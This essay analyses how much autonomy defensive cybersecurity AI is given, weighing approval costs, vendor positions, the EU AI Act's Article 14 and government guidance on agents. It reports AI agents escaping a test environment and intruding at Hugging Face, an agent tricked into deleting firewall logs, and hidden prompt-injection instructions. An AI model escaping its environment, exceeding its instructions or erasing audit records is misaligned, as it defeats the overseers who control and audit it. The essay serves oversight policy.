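Anthropic's February 2026 study of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, provides some of the best data on how people extend an AI's autonomy. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts Anthropic's text, adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

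A SOC may not be able to make the same change. A programmer can watch a coding agent work and stop it between steps, but the software at QNET isolated a device before any analyst intervened. The figures may also overstate how much individuals change, because people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced.

The evidence from cyber defence is more anecdotal. Darktrace reports that many customers move from approving each action to full autonomy within weeks, but it sells the software and gives no figures. In 2021 Microsoft made full automation the default for customers testing new features, which shows that a vendor can widen the software's authority for many organisations at once. Organisations also tighten limits after an incident. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both began releasing changes in stages where they had previously sent them everywhere at once,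 though these rules covered the release of updates, not what an AI may do alone.

A steady loosening of limits on defensive AI is plausible, but it is not an established trend. Vendors such as Microsoft or Darktrace could help settle the question by publishing how many customers raised or lowered the level of automation each year, and what those customers did in the six months after the software wrongly cut off something important.

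### The case for fewer limits

Loosening limits is fine if the software no longer needs them. At RSAC, Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, said that human approval is too slow for many defences when an AI agent is attacking. Emma Smith, Vodafone's security chief, argued instead from scale, saying that security teams already rely least on controls that depend on people's behaviour and most on automated ones that they can test over time. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said that his company had already dropped human-led defence in some high-confidence cases.

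The Cipher Brief adds that keeping a person in the loop was once necessary, because no software could carry out a response from start to finish, but is now a choice that needs justifying. It cites the Zero Day Clock, which security researchers run to track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will reach one minute by 2028. If human review exists only in name, it delays the response without protecting the organisation, which may also take other risks because it believes somebody is checking.

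The arithmetic gives this case more force than its advocates do. Under the earlier assumptions, where an analyst catches nine in ten mistakes, approval is worth having only if:

> Share of isolations that are wrong × 0.9 × harm of a wrong isolation > share that are right × cost of the delay

In the order server example, the software made ten wrong isolations and two right ones a month, so only 17% were right. If a wrong isolation costs $30,000 and a 20-minute delay costs $100,000, requiring approval saves money only while fewer than about 21% of isolations are right. If 98% were right, a wrong isolation would have to cost more than $5.4 million for approval to be worth the delay. If a company's software improved that much, these costs alone would not justify keeping the approval step.

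That accuracy is a plausible target. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the software firm Dariel, told IT-Online that business leaders should say which processes can tolerate an AI acting immediately, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of its actions will be mistakes that somebody has to reverse by hand. But he offered this figure as an illustration, not a measurement, and the company would need the error rate for its own servers.

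### Who is on each side

Most people in this dispute sell something related to it. Aubley (2026), chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defence, urges defenders in *Autonomous AI Defense* to take AI "off the leash". He claims attackers get an average head start of 241 days. Even if that is right, a delay of months is mostly a failure to detect the intruder, which removing a 20-minute approval wouldn't fix. On the other side, Durbin (2026) argues in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense* that few organisations can vouch for the data their AI relies on, so software that acts on its own conclusions can compound an error.

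| Speaker | Interest | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Francis deSouza, Google Cloud | Sells security products | Approval is too slow for many defences |
| Emma Smith, Vodafone | Defends her own company | Approval won't last at large scale |
| Shaun Khalfan, PayPal | Defends his own company | Has already removed people in some cases |
| Curt Aubley, Sevii | Sells autonomous defence | Automate low-risk machines, and ask before isolating, restarting or patching high-value ones |
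| Sasha Slankamenac, Dariel | Builds software for clients | Give the AI less authority as the consequences grow |
| Steve Durbin, Information Security Forum | Sells research and advice to members | Require approval by default, but allow automatic containment in the first seconds |
| Erez Yalon, Checkmarx | Sells security testing | Most organisations aren't mature enough to remove people |
| David Boda, Nationwide Building Society | Defends his own company | Wouldn't let an agent lead today, but is preparing for it |

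The three speakers who defend their own companies are probably the most informative, and they disagree. Khalfan describes something PayPal has done, although IT Brew doesn't report which cases it covers or how often the software has been wrong. Boda expects to need such a system because criminals will use the technology too, so his objection is mainly about timing.

Aubley and Durbin are closer than their slogans suggest. Aubley would still ask a person before isolating a high-value server, and Durbin would let software contain an attack before anyone has read the alert. But both could accept automatic isolation for an office laptop and human approval for the order server. They would probably disagree about the many machines in between.

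### When speed and control really conflict

Speed and control conflict less than deSouza's remarks suggest, because many of the most urgent actions in cyber defence are reversible. This argument is weaker when the action is disconnecting a busy server, since staff can reconnect it but can't recover the hours of lost service.

The Zero Day Clock is also about patching, which is slower than containment. It supports installing patches faster, but Zhang and colleagues found that AI-written patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. A company could instead block access to the vulnerable program immediately, which is easy to reverse, and take a few hours to test the patch. But it can't do that for a program its customers need all day.

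A large-scale wrong action is itself a defensive failure, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that risk. If the software makes 1,000 isolations a month with 98% accuracy, staff can easily reverse the 20 mistakes when they are scattered. If a faulty update makes it isolate 500 servers at once, at $30,000 each, the company loses $15 million. This risk is a better reason for rate limits and staged release than for approval, because an analyst can't review 500 requests in time. Someone who accepts the case for removing approvals therefore has a stronger reason to keep the rate limits.

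Accuracy figures also describe past events, and an attacker can choose future ones, as Enriquez did in the lockout experiment. Attackers can also hide instructions in the text that a defensive agent reads, so Slankamenac would enforce any limit that matters by withholding the permission from the agent's account, not by adding a line to its prompt. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent with broad access that installs updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. A human reviewer might have caught that request, but perhaps not after already reviewing about 200 others that day.

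None of these replies helps when the only effective action is urgent and irreversible. Suppose a thief has a hospital's laptop and is copying patient records from it. Isolating the laptop is useless because he is holding it, and wiping it will work only while it is still online, perhaps for another minute. If the suspected thief is really a doctor working from a new address, the wipe destroys her unsaved work. Nobody can review the case in a minute, so the hospital has to let the software wipe the laptop without human approval or accept that some records will be stolen.

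Preparation can sometimes remove the dilemma. If the hospital encrypts the disk and keeps a spare key, the software can delete the laptop's own key, which locks the records without destroying them. There are fewer such options for industrial equipment, where an emergency stop may ruin machinery or cut power to people who need it, while waiting may cause an accident.

Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term "governance latency gap" for cases where safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. People can then exercise control only beforehand, by choosing the conditions under which the machine acts. If they choose badly, neither a veto nor a rollback will help. None of the speakers IT Brew quotes gives an example of such a case, so it is hard to tell how often defenders face one. A company can still list its own cases in advance and decide each one separately, which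 is much safer than using them to justify wider authority in general.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A legal requirement could make limits last longer, because a company would have less reason to fear that competitors were dropping theirs. The best-known candidate is the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces as amended in July 2026. It requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

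Article 14 covers stopping the machine and, to some extent, undoing what it did, but it doesn't require that anyone can still do the machine's work. A company could have a working stop button and comply fully, even if its analysts would never dare to press it because they could no longer do the work themselves.

The article probably doesn't cover most cyber-defence tools. AI counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of critical infrastructure such as electricity or water supply. But *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the act's introductory text, says components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't qualify as safety components. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the Commission's draft guidelines the same way in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

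The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* don't cover a defensive AI that isolates an electricity substation by itself. The document classes AI that monitors a grid's networks for cyberattacks as outside the high-risk category, but in that example the software only alerts security staff and works independently of the systems that run the grid. AI that detects anomalies in the grid's operation and supports decisions about shutting it down is high-risk. The vendor of an AI that isolates substations could argue that its purpose is solely cybersecurity, while a regulator could reply that it directly affects the power supply.

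Product law may offer another route. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treats AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk. That interpretation may no longer hold after the 2026 amendments, and it would cover only some products.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to The National Law Review, the amending regulation moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

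### Official guidance on agents and industrial systems

Government guidance goes further than the act on keeping people able to work without AI. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with partners in several countries, covers AI in industrial control systems. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It advises operators to train people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or their own senses, to set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency plans. It also says that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings.

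The document comes close to a full description of recoverable control, but it is voluntary and explicitly imposes no requirements. Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, which sell automated defence, contributed to it, though it doesn't obviously favour their products.

The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is also advisory. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to widen its access or, after failures, reduce it. They say that people should decide which actions need approval, and that the agent should never make that decision or change its own permissions. They also advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards mature. These recommendations directly address the loosening of limits, but they don't specify what evaluation results would justify widening or narrowing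 them.

The guidance is also hard to apply to defensive AI. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude isolating a server. In the same month, ASD's ACSC recommended that defenders consider using AI to run several response playbooks at machine speed, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. In the same document, it also calls for human approval of any "high impact or state-changing" action. Isolating a laptop changes its state, so a company that followed this literally would have to wait for approval and could not respond at machine speed. ACSC probably intends to let software take small, reversible actions alone, but companies have to work that out for themselves.

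The agencies did not loosen their advice when attacks became more alarming. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had broken out of their intended environment during a test. The case supports both sides of the dispute because the attackers were fast and capable, but were also AI agents that had exceeded their instructions. The directorate saw AI agents as a potential force multiplier for defenders, but advised increasing their autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

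| Text | Stopping the AI | Undoing its actions | Doing its work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stop button and safe state | People can reverse its output | Not required | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, for high-risk systems only |
| CISA on industrial systems | Ways to bypass or disable the AI | Restoration from backups | Keep manual skills and be able to return to manual control | Voluntary |
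| ASD's ACSC on AI agents | Live interruption | Rollback and reversible actions | Test incident-response teams regularly, though not specifically without AI | Advisory |

Australia's standard for AI agents in government comes closer to an obligation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches and rollback that can quickly halt an agent and restore the last known safe state. Its "must" applies to complying with related laws and policies, so the passage on kill switches may not be binding. The standard is written for government agencies, not private companies.

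Yazdinejad and colleagues find that the G7's and OECD's AI principles support human oversight in general terms but set no working limits for defences that act in milliseconds. They also find that UN norms on cyber conflict don't address bounded autonomy. Most of these international frameworks assume that a person is present when the decision is made.

Outside AI, a binding rule already requires North American electricity coordinators to practise recovery in restoration drills. A regulator could similarly require a hospital or power company to show every year that its staff, or a contractor, can halt its defensive AI, reverse a set of test actions and contain a simulated attack without the AI. The rule would let the organization drop approvals that no longer catch mistakes, but make it harder to cut the people who could take over.
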